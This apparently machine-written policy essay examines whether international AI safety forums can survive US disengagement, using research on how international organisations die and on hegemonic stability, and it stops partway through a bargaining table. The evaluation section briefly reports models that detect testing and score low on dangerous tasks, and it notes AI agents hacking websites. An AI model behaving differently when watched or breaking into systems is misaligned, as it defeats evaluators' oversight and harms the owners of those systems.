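# Whether international forums on AI safety last when a state that hosts the leading developers turns away

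## The forums on frontier AI and the states that host the developers

Since 2023 governments have set up a series of summits, two expert panels and a network of testing institutes to coordinate on the safety of the most capable AI systems. Nearly all the companies that build those systems are based in the United States or China, and by most measures the United States has a much larger share. The US government helped found the network in 2024, but by the autumn of 2026 the US president was telling other heads of government that he would not allow global rules on AI. When leading members turned away from international economic bodies in earlier cases, some of those bodies lost their purpose while others carried on.

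### Frontier AI and how evaluators test it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can handle a wide range of tasks, from drafting a contract to writing software. The models that qualify change as the technology improves, and it improves so quickly that tests soon become too easy. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Many current models also work as agents that plan, use software tools and carry out long jobs with little human oversight.

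Evaluating a model means measuring what it can do and how it behaves, ideally before its public release. The simplest evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. More realistic ones give the model a task in a working computer environment, such as breaking into a simulated network. Evaluators look hardest for abilities that would help someone attack infrastructure or build a biological weapon, and they try to bypass the safeguards meant to block such requests. The developer can then release the model, restrict it or hold it back. According to the panel, leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they set the thresholds themselves, and no standard outside check exists.

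Testing before release matters most when the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Once people have downloaded them, the developer can no longer monitor how they use the model or intervene. Outside testers have trouble getting enough access to closed models. The panel found that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Some methods need more than that, such as access to a model's internal activations to check them for signs of dishonesty. Test results can be misleading even when testers have good access. A model may have memorised the answers during training. Some models can also detect signs that they are being tested, and a low score on a dangerous task may then understate what they can do.

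### Why governments want to do this together

The most obvious reason for international forums on AI is that harm crosses borders. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, hacked into several websites, including an Australian government portal, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres has concluded that national measures alone are not enough, according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*.

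Cost is another reason for governments to cooperate. Realistic test environments are expensive to build, and few organisations have paid for them. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the staff to assess a frontier model. If governments each develop their own tests for the same few models, they repeat much of the work, and a company that sells worldwide may face a different set of demands in each country. Some repetition may be useful, though. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue that overlapping efforts act as natural experiments and leave a fallback when one of them fails. They oppose a single global regulator for roughly that reason, but still think governments need to align their approaches.

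Governments also fear losing ground. One that slows its own developers while others do not may give up an economic and military lead for little gain in safety. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance, Investment* quotes the co-chairs of the UN panel as saying that the race for competitive advantage is "leading the world into risks" on a large scale. A rule that binds every serious competitor would ease the fear, but the fear also makes such a rule harder to agree on, because a government in the lead may doubt that its rivals would comply. President Trump has warned that wide-reaching international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China.

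### Where the developers and the computing power are

A host state is a state where leading frontier AI developers are based, which today chiefly means the United States and China. The UN panel counted 59 notable AI models from institutions in the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. Private firms produced 91% of these models. "Notable" is a broader category than "frontier", but the panel also reports that companies in the two countries develop almost all of the leading general-purpose models.

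Computing power, the stock of specialised chips on which developers train and run models, is even more lopsided. In 2025, the United States had 75% of the capacity in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%, according to the panel. In an October 2026 entry in its *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI estimated from customs records and domestic production data that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 was in the United States and about 10% was in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The two sets of figures measure different things, but the Chinese figure is less certain in both because chips smuggled in by the end of 2025 made up roughly a third of China's total, by Epoch AI's median estimate.

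A third measure is who owns the computing power. Epoch AI calculated from chip purchases that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of those chips are in data centres abroad, so a foreign country may host chips whose owner is subject to the US government's authority.

The two host states are therefore unequal. China is a serious developer but a distant second in hardware, producing about a third of the notable models with about a seventh of the computing power or less. All other countries, including ones as large as India and Japan, share the remainder. Some of them hold important parts of the supply chain, though. One Dutch firm dominates the market for machines that print advanced chips, and one Taiwanese firm dominates the manufacture of the chips.

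### The existing forums

Six arrangements make up most of the international work on frontier AI. They differ considerably in membership and in whether their agreements are binding.

**The summit series.** The British government convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, with China among the participants. The governments there issued a declaration on the opportunities of AI and its potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (quoted in Natorski, 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). Summits followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and India in February 2026. Each host sets the agenda and the invitation list, and the declarations have no legal force. The titles have also changed, to "AI Action Summit" in Paris and "AI Impact Summit" in India.

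The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. AI safety institutes are government offices that study and test advanced models. The Network's mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) lists four tasks: research, common testing practices (including joint exercises), shared ways of interpreting results, and help for countries with less capacity. The statement imposes no duties, and members promise to share results "as appropriate". In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement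 and evaluations driven forward*. China has never been a member, so the Network has included only one of the two main host states, the United States.

**The International AI Safety Report.** The governments at Bletchley also asked for a regular review of the science. The British government commissions it, the UK AI Security Institute houses its secretariat, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), more than 100 experts contributed to that edition, and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich economies) each nominated someone to its advisory panel. The nominees give technical feedback and endorse no policy, so governments can take part without committing themselves to anything. This probably helps explain why so many do.

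**The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.** The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity (The Standard, *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*). Two are from the United States and two from China. The panel reports on evidence and disagreements without prescribing policy. Governments discuss its findings with companies, academics and civil society at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The panel will prepare its next annual report for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Neither body can make rules. According to Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, the panel is meant to build the evidence base and the Dialogue to turn it into direction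 for policymakers.

**The G7 Hiroshima process.** The G7 is a group of seven large advanced economies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the EU also takes part. Its leaders started the Hiroshima process in 2023, under Japan's presidency, and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI.

**The Council of Europe convention.** The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a framework convention on AI in 2024. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so frontier models are only part of its subject. States outside Europe may join. It is the only treaty among the six, and it legally binds the states that ratify it.

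These forums leave out many countries. The UN panel cites a count of 118 states, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. The UN bodies are formally open to all of them, but a government without technical staff may gain little from taking part.

### Multilateral, small-group and bilateral arrangements

Political scientists usually define multilateralism as coordination among three or more states according to general principles. These principles must set out proper conduct for a whole class of actions, regardless of who is involved. Natorski takes this definition from the political scientist John Ruggie. A rule that every member must report serious AI incidents would be general in this sense, unlike a promise to warn one particular rival. The Global Dialogue is multilateral because any UN member may attend on the same terms.

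A small-group arrangement is limited to a few chosen governments, and others can join only by invitation, if at all. On 15 November 2026 in San Francisco, the United States and nine partners signed Pax Silica, a declaration on sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and secure supply chains. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* lists the partners as Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Australia, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Six of the ten signatories also belong to the Network. Network members Canada, France, Kenya and the EU did not sign.

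A bilateral arrangement is an agreement or channel between two governments. In September 2026 the United States and China were discussing a line of communication for AI concerns, and the US government announced one on 25 September, after President Xi Jinping's visit.

In practice, these categories overlap. The G7 is a forum that meets every year, but it is also a small group. The Network has a closed list of ten members, but one of its tasks is to share tools with countries outside it. The categories differ in how much the participants can hope to agree on. Kerry and colleagues expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded allies and only narrow common ground in wider bodies that include both the United States and China. They also think some subjects require the participation of both countries. On military uses of AI, they see no broader consensus unless the two agree first.

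### The change in the American position

In May 2024 a US Department of Commerce official sat on the advisory panel for the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, and that November the Network launched in the United States, one of its founding members. Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025) reports that the United States had rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies by 1 November 2025, when Xi promoted a Chinese plan for a world AI organisation at an Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit that Trump did not attend. In December 2025, however, the British government still listed the United States as a member of the renamed Network. On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, and announced that US documents would call the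 technology "super intelligence", according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. Leaders of more than 20 countries had just called for binding safety measures, in an appeal that neither the United States nor China signed. On 19 November 2026, four days after the Pax Silica signing, Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". In the same speech he called the technology "almost completely good" and said that its "bad elements" needed very careful management, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

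Both speeches attacked regulation and control, but five of the six forums do not regulate anything. A government could therefore hold Trump's stated view and still send staff to joint testing exercises or nominate an expert to a panel.

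## What counts as disengagement, and what counts as a forum that lasts

A government disengages from a forum when it wholly or partly withdraws its membership, money, signature, staff, information or consent. It can do this without leaving the forum, and some of the less visible steps can do more harm than a formal exit. Judging the harm also requires defining what it means for a forum to last, since many international bodies keep meeting long after they have stopped changing what governments do.

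### Seven degrees of disengagement

Formal exit is the easiest form of disengagement to recognise, because the state gives notice under the founding treaty and stops being a member. In 1995 the United States announced that it would leave the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which promotes industry in poorer countries. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) report in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* that the exit cost UNIDO a quarter of its budget.

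A refusal to sign can have the same effect when an agreement runs out. The treaty behind the International Tin Council, which tried to keep the price of tin stable, expired in 1982. The United States and Brazil, both founding members, did not sign the next one and so left without giving notice.

A state can also remain a member but stop paying. *After Exit* (Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021), a study of American withdrawals since 1945, includes the US decision in 2011 to cut off all funding for UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, even though the United States was still a member.

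A state can block decisions in any body that needs every member's consent. The United States, for example, has for years blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body. A milder form of disengagement is sending a lower-level delegation. In September 2025 Trump said he would skip that year's G20 summit (19 large economies, the EU and the African Union) in Johannesburg and send Vice President J.D. Vance, according to B1TV's *Trump a anunțat că summitul G20 va avea loc*.

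Withholding information is the hardest step for outsiders to see. In 2021 the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) said that an expert team investigating the origins of Covid-19 had struggled to get raw data in China, which remained a full WHO member.

Finally, a state can build a rival arrangement. China opened the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2016 while keeping its seat at the World Bank. *The Cooptation Dilemma* (Heinkelmann-Wild, Kruck and Zangl, 2024) argues that in trade, the United States is contesting the inclusive institutions it set up and moving towards more exclusive ones.

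A state can take these steps one after another. Heinkelmann-Wild notes that the United States has sometimes cut a body's funding before ending its membership. A state that has left can also pressure those who remain, as the first Trump administration did with the Iran nuclear deal and with UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees.

### Why formal exit is often not the most damaging

A formal exit is public and has a date. Many treaties impose a waiting period of a year or two, during which the departing state still owes its dues, so the other members and the staff have time to plan. UNIDO cut its staff and restructured after the United States announced it would leave. Britain and Germany decided to stay because of those reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland pledged extra money.

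A state that leaves a forum also gives up its vote there. Japan spent years trying to persuade the International Whaling Commission to lift its 1986 ban on commercial whaling, and announced its departure when that failed. The countries that stayed were fewer but agreed more with each other. If Japan had stayed and obstructed, the commission would have kept receiving its dues but would probably have remained deadlocked. Blocking is worst in bodies that decide by consensus, because a single government can stop all the others from acting and can also veto any change to the consensus rule.

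Leaving hurts a state's standing in ways that the quieter steps may not. *Exit from International Organizations* reports that other states become less willing to sign treaties with a country that has withdrawn from an organisation, and that investors see it as a greater political risk, although the material losses are small on average. A government that wants to weaken a forum with little harm to itself therefore has some reason to stay in it and do less.

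There is little statistical evidence on whether formal withdrawal harms an institution more than other kinds of disengagement. Heinkelmann-Wild compared "hard" withdrawals, in which the United States gave up its formal participation, with "soft" ones, in which it failed to ratify an agreement it had signed or cut its funding completely. He found no significant difference in how the institutions fared afterwards. That counts against the idea that formal exit is uniquely harmful, but he did not test the effects of blocking decisions, sending junior delegations or withholding information. The claim that these can be worse than leaving rests on individual cases and on the reasoning that one member can block any decision that requires consensus.

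Some exits do serious damage, usually because the departing state has something the others cannot replace. When Australia announced in 1991 that it would leave the International Bauxite Association, it produced 30% of the world's bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium. The association ran short of money and later dissolved.

### Survival and influence

A forum survives if it still exists and meets, and it has influence if it changes what governments or companies do. A forum can survive without influence, as is common among economic organisations. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, calls a body a zombie if it keeps some offices and meetings going but makes little progress on its own goals.

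The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African economic organisation, shows how long such a condition can last. It met until 1994, when Libya refused to take its turn in the presidency. An attempt to revive it in 2001 collapsed when Morocco's foreign minister stayed away, and the full group did not meet again until 2012. Researchers who recorded only whether an organisation existed counted it as active throughout.

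A forum can also become influential in a field other than the one it was created for, so judging it only by its original purpose can miss that influence. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) achieved little in trade, its original purpose, but from 1990 it built what many observers regard as the most effective peacekeeping arrangements in Africa.

Five indicators can distinguish the two conditions. Outsiders can check most of them from public records, but they may have to ask members about shared information.

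| Indicator | What to check | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Who comes, and at what rank, compared with earlier meetings | A leader may come only to meet another leader |
| Outputs | Whether members adopt the texts, and who refuses | Vague texts are easy to adopt |
| Information | Whether members hand over data or test results, and how soon | Members may share only what costs them nothing |
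| Citation | Whether national rules or company policies refer to the outputs | The government or company may have decided already |
| Disputes | Whether members bring their disagreements to the forum | Some forums have no procedure for disputes |

Attendance and adopted texts mostly show that a forum is surviving. They can also give early warning of decline. Gray describes dying organisations as ones whose members stop paying dues and send fewer and less senior delegates. Shared information, citations and disputes are better evidence of influence, since each requires a government or company to do something outside the meeting room. None of the five proves influence alone, because a company, for example, might cite an international code for a practice it would have followed anyway. The most convincing evidence is a government or company that changed its behaviour after the forum acted and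 had no other obvious reason to.

### What the studies of organisational death show

International organisations end more often than their reputation suggests. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020), in *What kills international organisations?*, tracked 561 intergovernmental organisations created between 1815 and 2006 and found that 216 no longer existed by 2016. Some ended when their treaties expired or their members voted to dissolve them. Others ended when members replaced them, merged them into another body or stopped using them. The death rate was highest in the 1930s and 1940s, with further peaks in the 1910s and 1990s. These decades largely coincide with the world wars, the Depression and the end of the Cold War.

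She also used survival analysis, which estimates how a given feature changes an organisation's risk of ending over time. Young organisations and those with few members were at greater risk, and security organisations were more than twice as likely to end as technical ones. She warns against treating the link between membership and survival as causal, because an organisation that works well may attract more members.

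One of her cases is close to a natural experiment. On 14 November 1936 Germany withdrew from several international river commissions. The Elbe and Oder commissions never met again, but the Rhine commission still operates. Germany left all three on the same day, so its exit alone cannot explain the difference.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas directly tested the effect of members' exits on 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014. They counted 136 deaths, fewer than Eilstrup-Sangiovanni did, partly because they left out organisations that members had replaced or merged. Only 7% of these deaths came after any member had withdrawn. In their survival models, neither the departure of an average member nor the departure of several members at once had a significant effect on the risk of death.

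The departure of a founding member did go with a higher risk. They estimate that the risk was about five times as high in the following year, with a margin of error from roughly 1.4 to 20 times. They also caution that a founder may leave because an organisation is already failing. The Tin Council fits that description, since new technology had cut demand for tin and outside producers were flooding the market.

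Their most surprising result is that the exit of an economically powerful member is associated with an organisation's survival. They suggest that such an exit may prompt reforms or bring the remaining members closer together. There is reason for caution, though, because the estimate implies a risk of death of practically zero. In this kind of model, that usually means that no organisation in the group died in the period studied, here the year after the announcement. Over a longer period, five of the 51 organisations that a powerful member left did die. The authors also write that none of the 12 organisations the United States left between 1919 and 2011 died, but their own list of cases includes the Tin Council, which did.

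There is also a selection problem, because powerful states belong to many large, old organisations that would probably have survived anyway. In about half of the cases studied, the powerful state eventually came back, and organisations tended to survive longer when it did. Part of that link is automatic, because a state can return only to an organisation that still exists.

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, asked which designs last longest. They drew a random sample of 150 organisations from the period 1815 to 2014 and recorded their rules, staff and members. Secretariat size was the only significant predictor of whether an organisation died, and those with larger staffs were more likely to survive. Clauses that let members amend the treaty, escape an obligation or withdraw made no measurable difference, although governments negotiate them to cope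 with shocks. Debre and Dijkstra favour the explanation that staff fight for their organisation. They acknowledge that major powers may instead pay for large staffs in the organisations they already value, and they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

None of these three studies measures influence. Gray came closer in a study of 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. She used a standard model that predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a shared language. She counted an organisation as alive if it met at least once a year and its members traded at least as much as the model predicted. By this measure, about 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

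The zombies are the important finding, because they make up more than a third of the sample and a count of deaths alone would miss them. But trade is an indirect measure. Members may trade heavily for reasons unrelated to the organisation, and many belong to several overlapping agreements, so an organisation classed as "alive" did not necessarily cause the trade. Gray also found that organisations did better when their staff had more independence and worked in more attractive cities. She used the US State Department's extra pay for difficult postings as a stand-in for how hard it is to recruit good staff. Governments might place a body they care little about in an unattractive city, though she doubts they would bother to found an organisation they expected to fail.

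Heinkelmann-Wild's study is the most relevant to a leading state's disengagement. He collected 115 cases in which the United States withdrew from an international organisation or agreement between 1945 and 2020, and compared each institution in the ten years before the withdrawal and the ten years after, or as many years as were available. An institution counted as resilient if participation, commitment and activity all held steady or grew. Signs of commitment included other states filling the budget gap or not publicly rejecting the rules. He found that 75 institutions (65%) were resilient and 40 (35%) decayed. Organisations were resilient more often than agreements (80% against 55%), although his subtotals for the two groups add up to 76 resilient cases instead of 75.

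Institutions were about 29 percentage points less likely to be resilient where the United States was still essential to the task or worked against them from outside. They were about 38 points more likely to be resilient where they had precise rules, their own staff and powers such as monitoring. Each other powerful member added about 2.5 points.

He relied on newspapers, think-tank reports and academic work to judge whether the United States was essential. Writers who already knew that an institution had declined may have been readier to call the United States indispensable, which would inflate the result. The same category also covers active sabotage, so the 29 points do not isolate the damage from losing an essential contribution. His test also mostly measures survival, so an institution with steady membership and regular meetings could pass it without changing anyone's behaviour. Heinkelmann-Wild's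 later *ExitUS Dataset* extends the count to more than 160 cases by 2024 and shows that American withdrawals are not confined to recent years.

The studies suggest that one state's exit does not usually end an organisation. They offer much less evidence on whether the organisation still matters afterwards. They mainly cover formal bodies, which have a treaty and usually a permanent secretariat, whereas the AI summits and the Network rest on declarations and voluntary cooperation. The G20 is a closer comparison because it also has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat.

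### The G20 without the United States, and then under it

The United States dropped its plan to send Vance to Johannesburg and boycotted the summit of 22 and 23 November 2025 altogether. Trump also pressed other governments not to sign a final declaration, but they went ahead anyway, according to Patrick (2026) in *The Middle Power Moment*. President Emmanuel Macron of France regretted the American absence but said "it should not block us". Within about three months, the United States had gone from planning to send a lower-level delegation to boycotting the summit, and then to pressing other governments, without giving up its membership.

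The G20 met the indicators for survival, though less clearly on attendance, because the presidents of China, Russia and Argentina also stayed away and sent lower-ranking representatives. The summit still produced a declaration over the objections of the United States, the group's largest economy. Patrick sees this as part of a pattern in 2025, when governments also concluded a pandemic treaty and a development finance agreement without the United States.

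The test of influence came about a week later, on 1 December 2025, when the rotating G20 presidency passed to the United States. Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would not invite South Africa to any G20 meeting during its presidency, while Poland, which is not a member, would take part, according to Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales*. He accused the South African government of obstructing negotiations and leaking confidential information, and dismissed its focus on climate change, diversity and aid.

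The US government reduced the G20 agenda to deregulation, energy supply and new technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the G20 had become "basically the G100" and wanted a more concentrated group, according to TRT World's *Trump announces Miami will host 2026 G20 summit*. Факты ICTV's *Когда саммит G20 2026 года* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the US trade representative had added forced labour, excess industrial capacity and the most-favoured-nation principle, under which a country offers all its trading partners the same terms.

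The members who adopted the Johannesburg declaration acted without the United States, but they could not carry their programme into the next year. The United States kept its turn as chair despite having stayed away, and soon controlled the agenda and the guest list. The seven degrees of disengagement do not cover the exclusion of South Africa, which had not withdrawn anything. In a forum without a treaty, a member's place may depend on the goodwill of whoever holds the chair. The AI summits have the same weakness, since each host decides whom to invite and what to discuss.

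The G20 seems to have recovered less in 2026 than attendance alone would suggest, because its most powerful member, the United States, came back on its own terms. The other governments seem to have accepted South Africa's exclusion, at least enough to keep taking part. WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026) lists China, Canada and Britain among the countries expected at the leaders' summit, at a golf resort owned by Trump's family. Trump has also invited President Vladimir Putin of Russia, who by late November had not said whether he would come.

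The summit is due on 14 and 15 December 2026, so as of early December it has no outcome yet. If the leaders adopt a joint declaration, its content will show whether the other countries gained anything by staying or only endorsed the American agenda. Britain's decision on whether to invite South Africa back when it holds the presidency in 2027 will be another sign.

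## Why a leading state prefers bilateral deals, and when the others can carry on

Researchers have argued since the 1970s about whether governments can cooperate without a leading state. The debate began with trade and money, when many scholars thought American dominance was ending. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger believed that a stable order needs one leader. The political scientist Robert Keohane replied that institutions stay useful after the state that built them has weakened, and Duncan Snidal added that a small group can take the leader's place. Lloyd Gruber focused more on the harm a strong state can do to others by going its own way.

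One invented example can test all four views. Nine smaller states and one leading state can join a forum. Each smaller state contributes 1 unit of something useful, such as test results, and the leading state contributes 6. Each participant gains 1 for every unit contributed and loses 3 by taking part. States outside the forum gain nothing. If all ten states join, they contribute 15 units and each has a net gain of 12. If the leading state leaves, 9 units remain and each smaller state has a net gain of 6. More generally, *n* smaller states on their own get *n* − 3 each, so three break even and four are enough for a net gain.

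When the leading state leaves, the others get half as much, but they still do better inside the forum than outside it. This result depends on some convenient assumptions, and each of the four authors would question a different one.

### A single leader

Kindleberger's argument, set out in a 1973 history of the Depression, became known as hegemonic stability theory. A hegemon is a state far stronger than the rest. He started from the idea that a stable world economy is a public good, meaning that nobody can exclude a country that has not contributed to it. Every government is therefore tempted to let others provide it. Only a very large state gains enough from stability to provide it alone, and Kindleberger did not expect several states to share the job. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, quote his conclusion that "there has to be a stabilizer—one stabilizer".

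The job was to keep a market open for goods that nobody else would buy, lend abroad during slumps, and act as lender of last resort. According to a book review from the Independent Institute, Kindleberger thought that between 1929 and 1931 Britain was unable to do this and the United States was unwilling.

The example fits his case if the benefits reach every state, whether or not it takes part. A smaller state then gives up 3 to add a unit that brings it only 1, so it does better by waiting for others. The leading state gives up 3 and gets 6 from its own contribution, so it goes ahead alone, and each smaller state gets 6 without contributing. If the leading state then stops, none of the others has a reason to start, and all ten end up with nothing.

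The main objection is that the theory needs two assumptions that often fail. Snidal (1985) points out in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* that the good at stake must be public and that states must be unable to act collectively. Many benefits of international bodies go only to members; for instance, only members of the International Monetary Fund can borrow from it. Once a forum can keep its benefits from outsiders, a state gains nothing by waiting for others to contribute, and the nine have a reason to carry on.

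The historical record is also mixed. Eichengreen (1987), in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, examined the gold standard before 1914, the unstable system between the wars and the dollar-based system that lasted until 1971. He thought that a dominant economy had helped at times, but he could not reconcile the theory with how much governments negotiated and collaborated even when one country dominated.

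Eichengreen also doubted that a leader would keep order by punishing others. In his model, two countries have fixed exchange rates, and either can devalue its currency to win an amount of output *g* from the other. Each devaluation causes monetary instability at a total cost of *c*, which the two countries bear in proportion to their size. If the smaller country has a share *s* of world output, it gains by devaluing when *g* is greater than *sc*. The larger country gains by retaliating only when *g* is greater than (1 − *s*)*c*. If *s* is 0.1, *c* is 10 and *g* is 3, the smaller country wins 3 at a cost of 1, while the larger one would bear a cost of 9 to win the 3 back, so it tolerates the breach. But if the larger country itself leaves the system, smaller ones are more likely to follow.

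Stone and his co-authors call hegemonic stability theory "rather thoroughly discredited", although they think it obvious that the distribution of power matters. Kindleberger's argument is still persuasive where outsiders share the benefits and no smaller state gains enough from its own contribution to justify making it. Published research on how to test AI models comes close to meeting these conditions because anyone can use it, but test results that governments share only with one another do not.

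### What an existing institution is worth

Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, accepted that a dominant state helps to create institutions but denied that they must decay when it weakens. He assumed that governments care only about their own interests. They often have something to gain from an agreement but find it hard to reach one, because each side has to find out what the others want and whether they will keep their word. An institution makes this easier by giving members common rules and a record of who has complied, and by helping their officials get to know one another. Because an institution is harder to build than to maintain, governments may sensibly keep one that they could not have created without the dominant state.

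Suppose that each state must put 7 into founding the forum in the example, and that only one round of benefits counts. Ten states would found it, because each would gain 12, but nine would not, because each would gain only 6. If ten states found it and the leader then leaves, the other nine will stay, because they have already put in the 7 and would gain 6 by staying and nothing by leaving.

This argument applies less clearly to a leader that leaves the forum. Keohane was writing about the 1970s, when the American share of the world economy had fallen but the United States still belonged to the main economic bodies. If the leader's contribution shrinks from 6 units to 4, the forum still has 13, but if the leader leaves, it has 9. In *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*, Keohane (2016) recalled that he had also expected American "egoism" to make the country less willing to invest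 in leadership. His theory therefore allows for a reluctant leader, but one that remains a member.

He also expected the decline to be slow because the postwar economic bodies were highly organised by historical standards, with dense networks of contact among working-level officials. The AI forums are younger and looser, so they have much less of this inertia. The title of Kindleberger's review of Keohane's book, *Hierarchy versus inertial cooperation* (1986), fairly describes the disagreement.

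### A small group in the leader's place

Keohane's argument explains why nine states might keep the arrangements they have. Snidal went further, and thought other states could replace the leader's contribution and even end up better off.

Cooperation is hardest in the version of the example where everyone benefits, including states that don't contribute. If four smaller states contribute, each has a net gain of 1. If one of them stops, the other three only break even and have no reason to continue, so the one that stopped soon loses its free benefit. A fifth contributor has less reason to keep contributing, since the other four can carry on without it. A small group can hold together if each member knows that its own exit would end the arrangement and if members can see who is contributing. Keohane thought that rich countries met these conditions in the 1980s, when their economic negotiations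 rarely depended on more than a few governments.

Snidal concluded from formal models that a leader's decline can improve the total outcome and distribute it more fairly. The example can reproduce this result. While the leader supplies everything alone, it gets 3 and each of the nine smaller states gets 6, for a total of 57. If the leader stops and all nine smaller states contribute instead, they still get 6 each, but the leader gets 9 without contributing and the total rises to 63. In Stone and his co-authors' more general model, more states tend to take part as the leader weakens. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) has a similar hope for the present, and expects any new or reformed order that emerges to be the work of middle powers, regional bodies, networks of officials, companies and campaign groups.

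But a group does not form just because its members would gain from it. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* argues that several great powers can do a leader's job together only if an institution already gives them reliable information and some way to hold one another to their promises. That is a reason to keep an existing forum, even a weak one, running while a leader is absent.

Snidal's result also requires the smaller states to contribute the same kind of thing the leader did. Nine units from nine states can replace six units from one if the units are money or staff, but not if the leader was contributing something that only it has. The leader may also do more than stop contributing.

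### The power to go it alone

In *Ruling the World*, Gruber explains why states join arrangements that make them worse off. Some states can gain from an arrangement among themselves whether or not anyone else joins. When they set it up, the others lose the status quo they preferred, and they join because staying out would leave them even worse off. Gruber calls the first group's ability to do this "go-it-alone power".

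Gruber's best-known case is the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). In *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*, Gruber (1999) argues that Mexico and Canada intensely disliked the agreement but joined because they did not want to be left behind, without any bullying by the United States.

In the example, suppose the leading state offers a benefit worth 8 to any state that leaves the forum and signs a bilateral deal. While the leader is still in the forum, nobody accepts, because membership is worth 12. Once the leader has left, membership is worth only 6, so the offer becomes attractive. The leader does not have to threaten anyone, because its departure has already lowered the value of staying. A state that accepts does so freely but is still 4 worse off than it was at the start.

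This works only if the leader can do without the forum, since it also gives up 12 by leaving. It might be able to if the forum's rules burdened it much more than they burdened anyone else. A host state could reasonably think they do, because rules on frontier AI would fall mostly on its own companies. If the burden of taking part were 16 instead of 3, the leader would lose 1 by staying.

Not everyone accepts Gruber's evidence. Cameron, in *North American Free Trade, Public Goods, and Asymmetrical Bargaining*, agrees that Canada was reluctant and expected little from NAFTA, but writes that Mexico was seeking economic benefits. If so, Mexico may have joined simply because it expected to gain. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credits Gruber with new insight into why states join international bodies but rejects his explanation for why there are so many of them. The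 dispute is hard to settle with cases like these because governments that have signed an agreement rarely admit they would have preferred none.

### Bargaining one to one

The larger party has an advantage in one-to-one bargaining because it loses less if the talks fail. In the full forum of ten, the leader's gain falls from 12 to 11 if a smaller state leaves, whereas each smaller state's gain falls from 12 to 6 if the leader leaves. A smaller state would therefore give up almost 6 to keep the leader in, while the leader would give up at most 1 to keep any one smaller state in. This makes a threat to leave valuable to the leader even if it never leaves.

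In a common benchmark from bargaining theory, each side gets its fallback, which is what it has if talks fail, plus half of whatever the deal adds. Suppose that a bilateral deal with the leader creates 10 units of value, that a smaller state must leave the forum to get it, and that the leader gets nothing if the deal fails. With nine members, the forum is worth 6 to each of them, so the deal adds 4. The smaller state gets 6 + 2 = 8, which is the offer in the example, and the leader keeps 2.

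The second state to negotiate is in a weaker position because the forum has already lost a member. The table shows the departures one by one.

| Members before the next departure | Net gain from staying | Offer if the parties split the difference | What the leader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 8 | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
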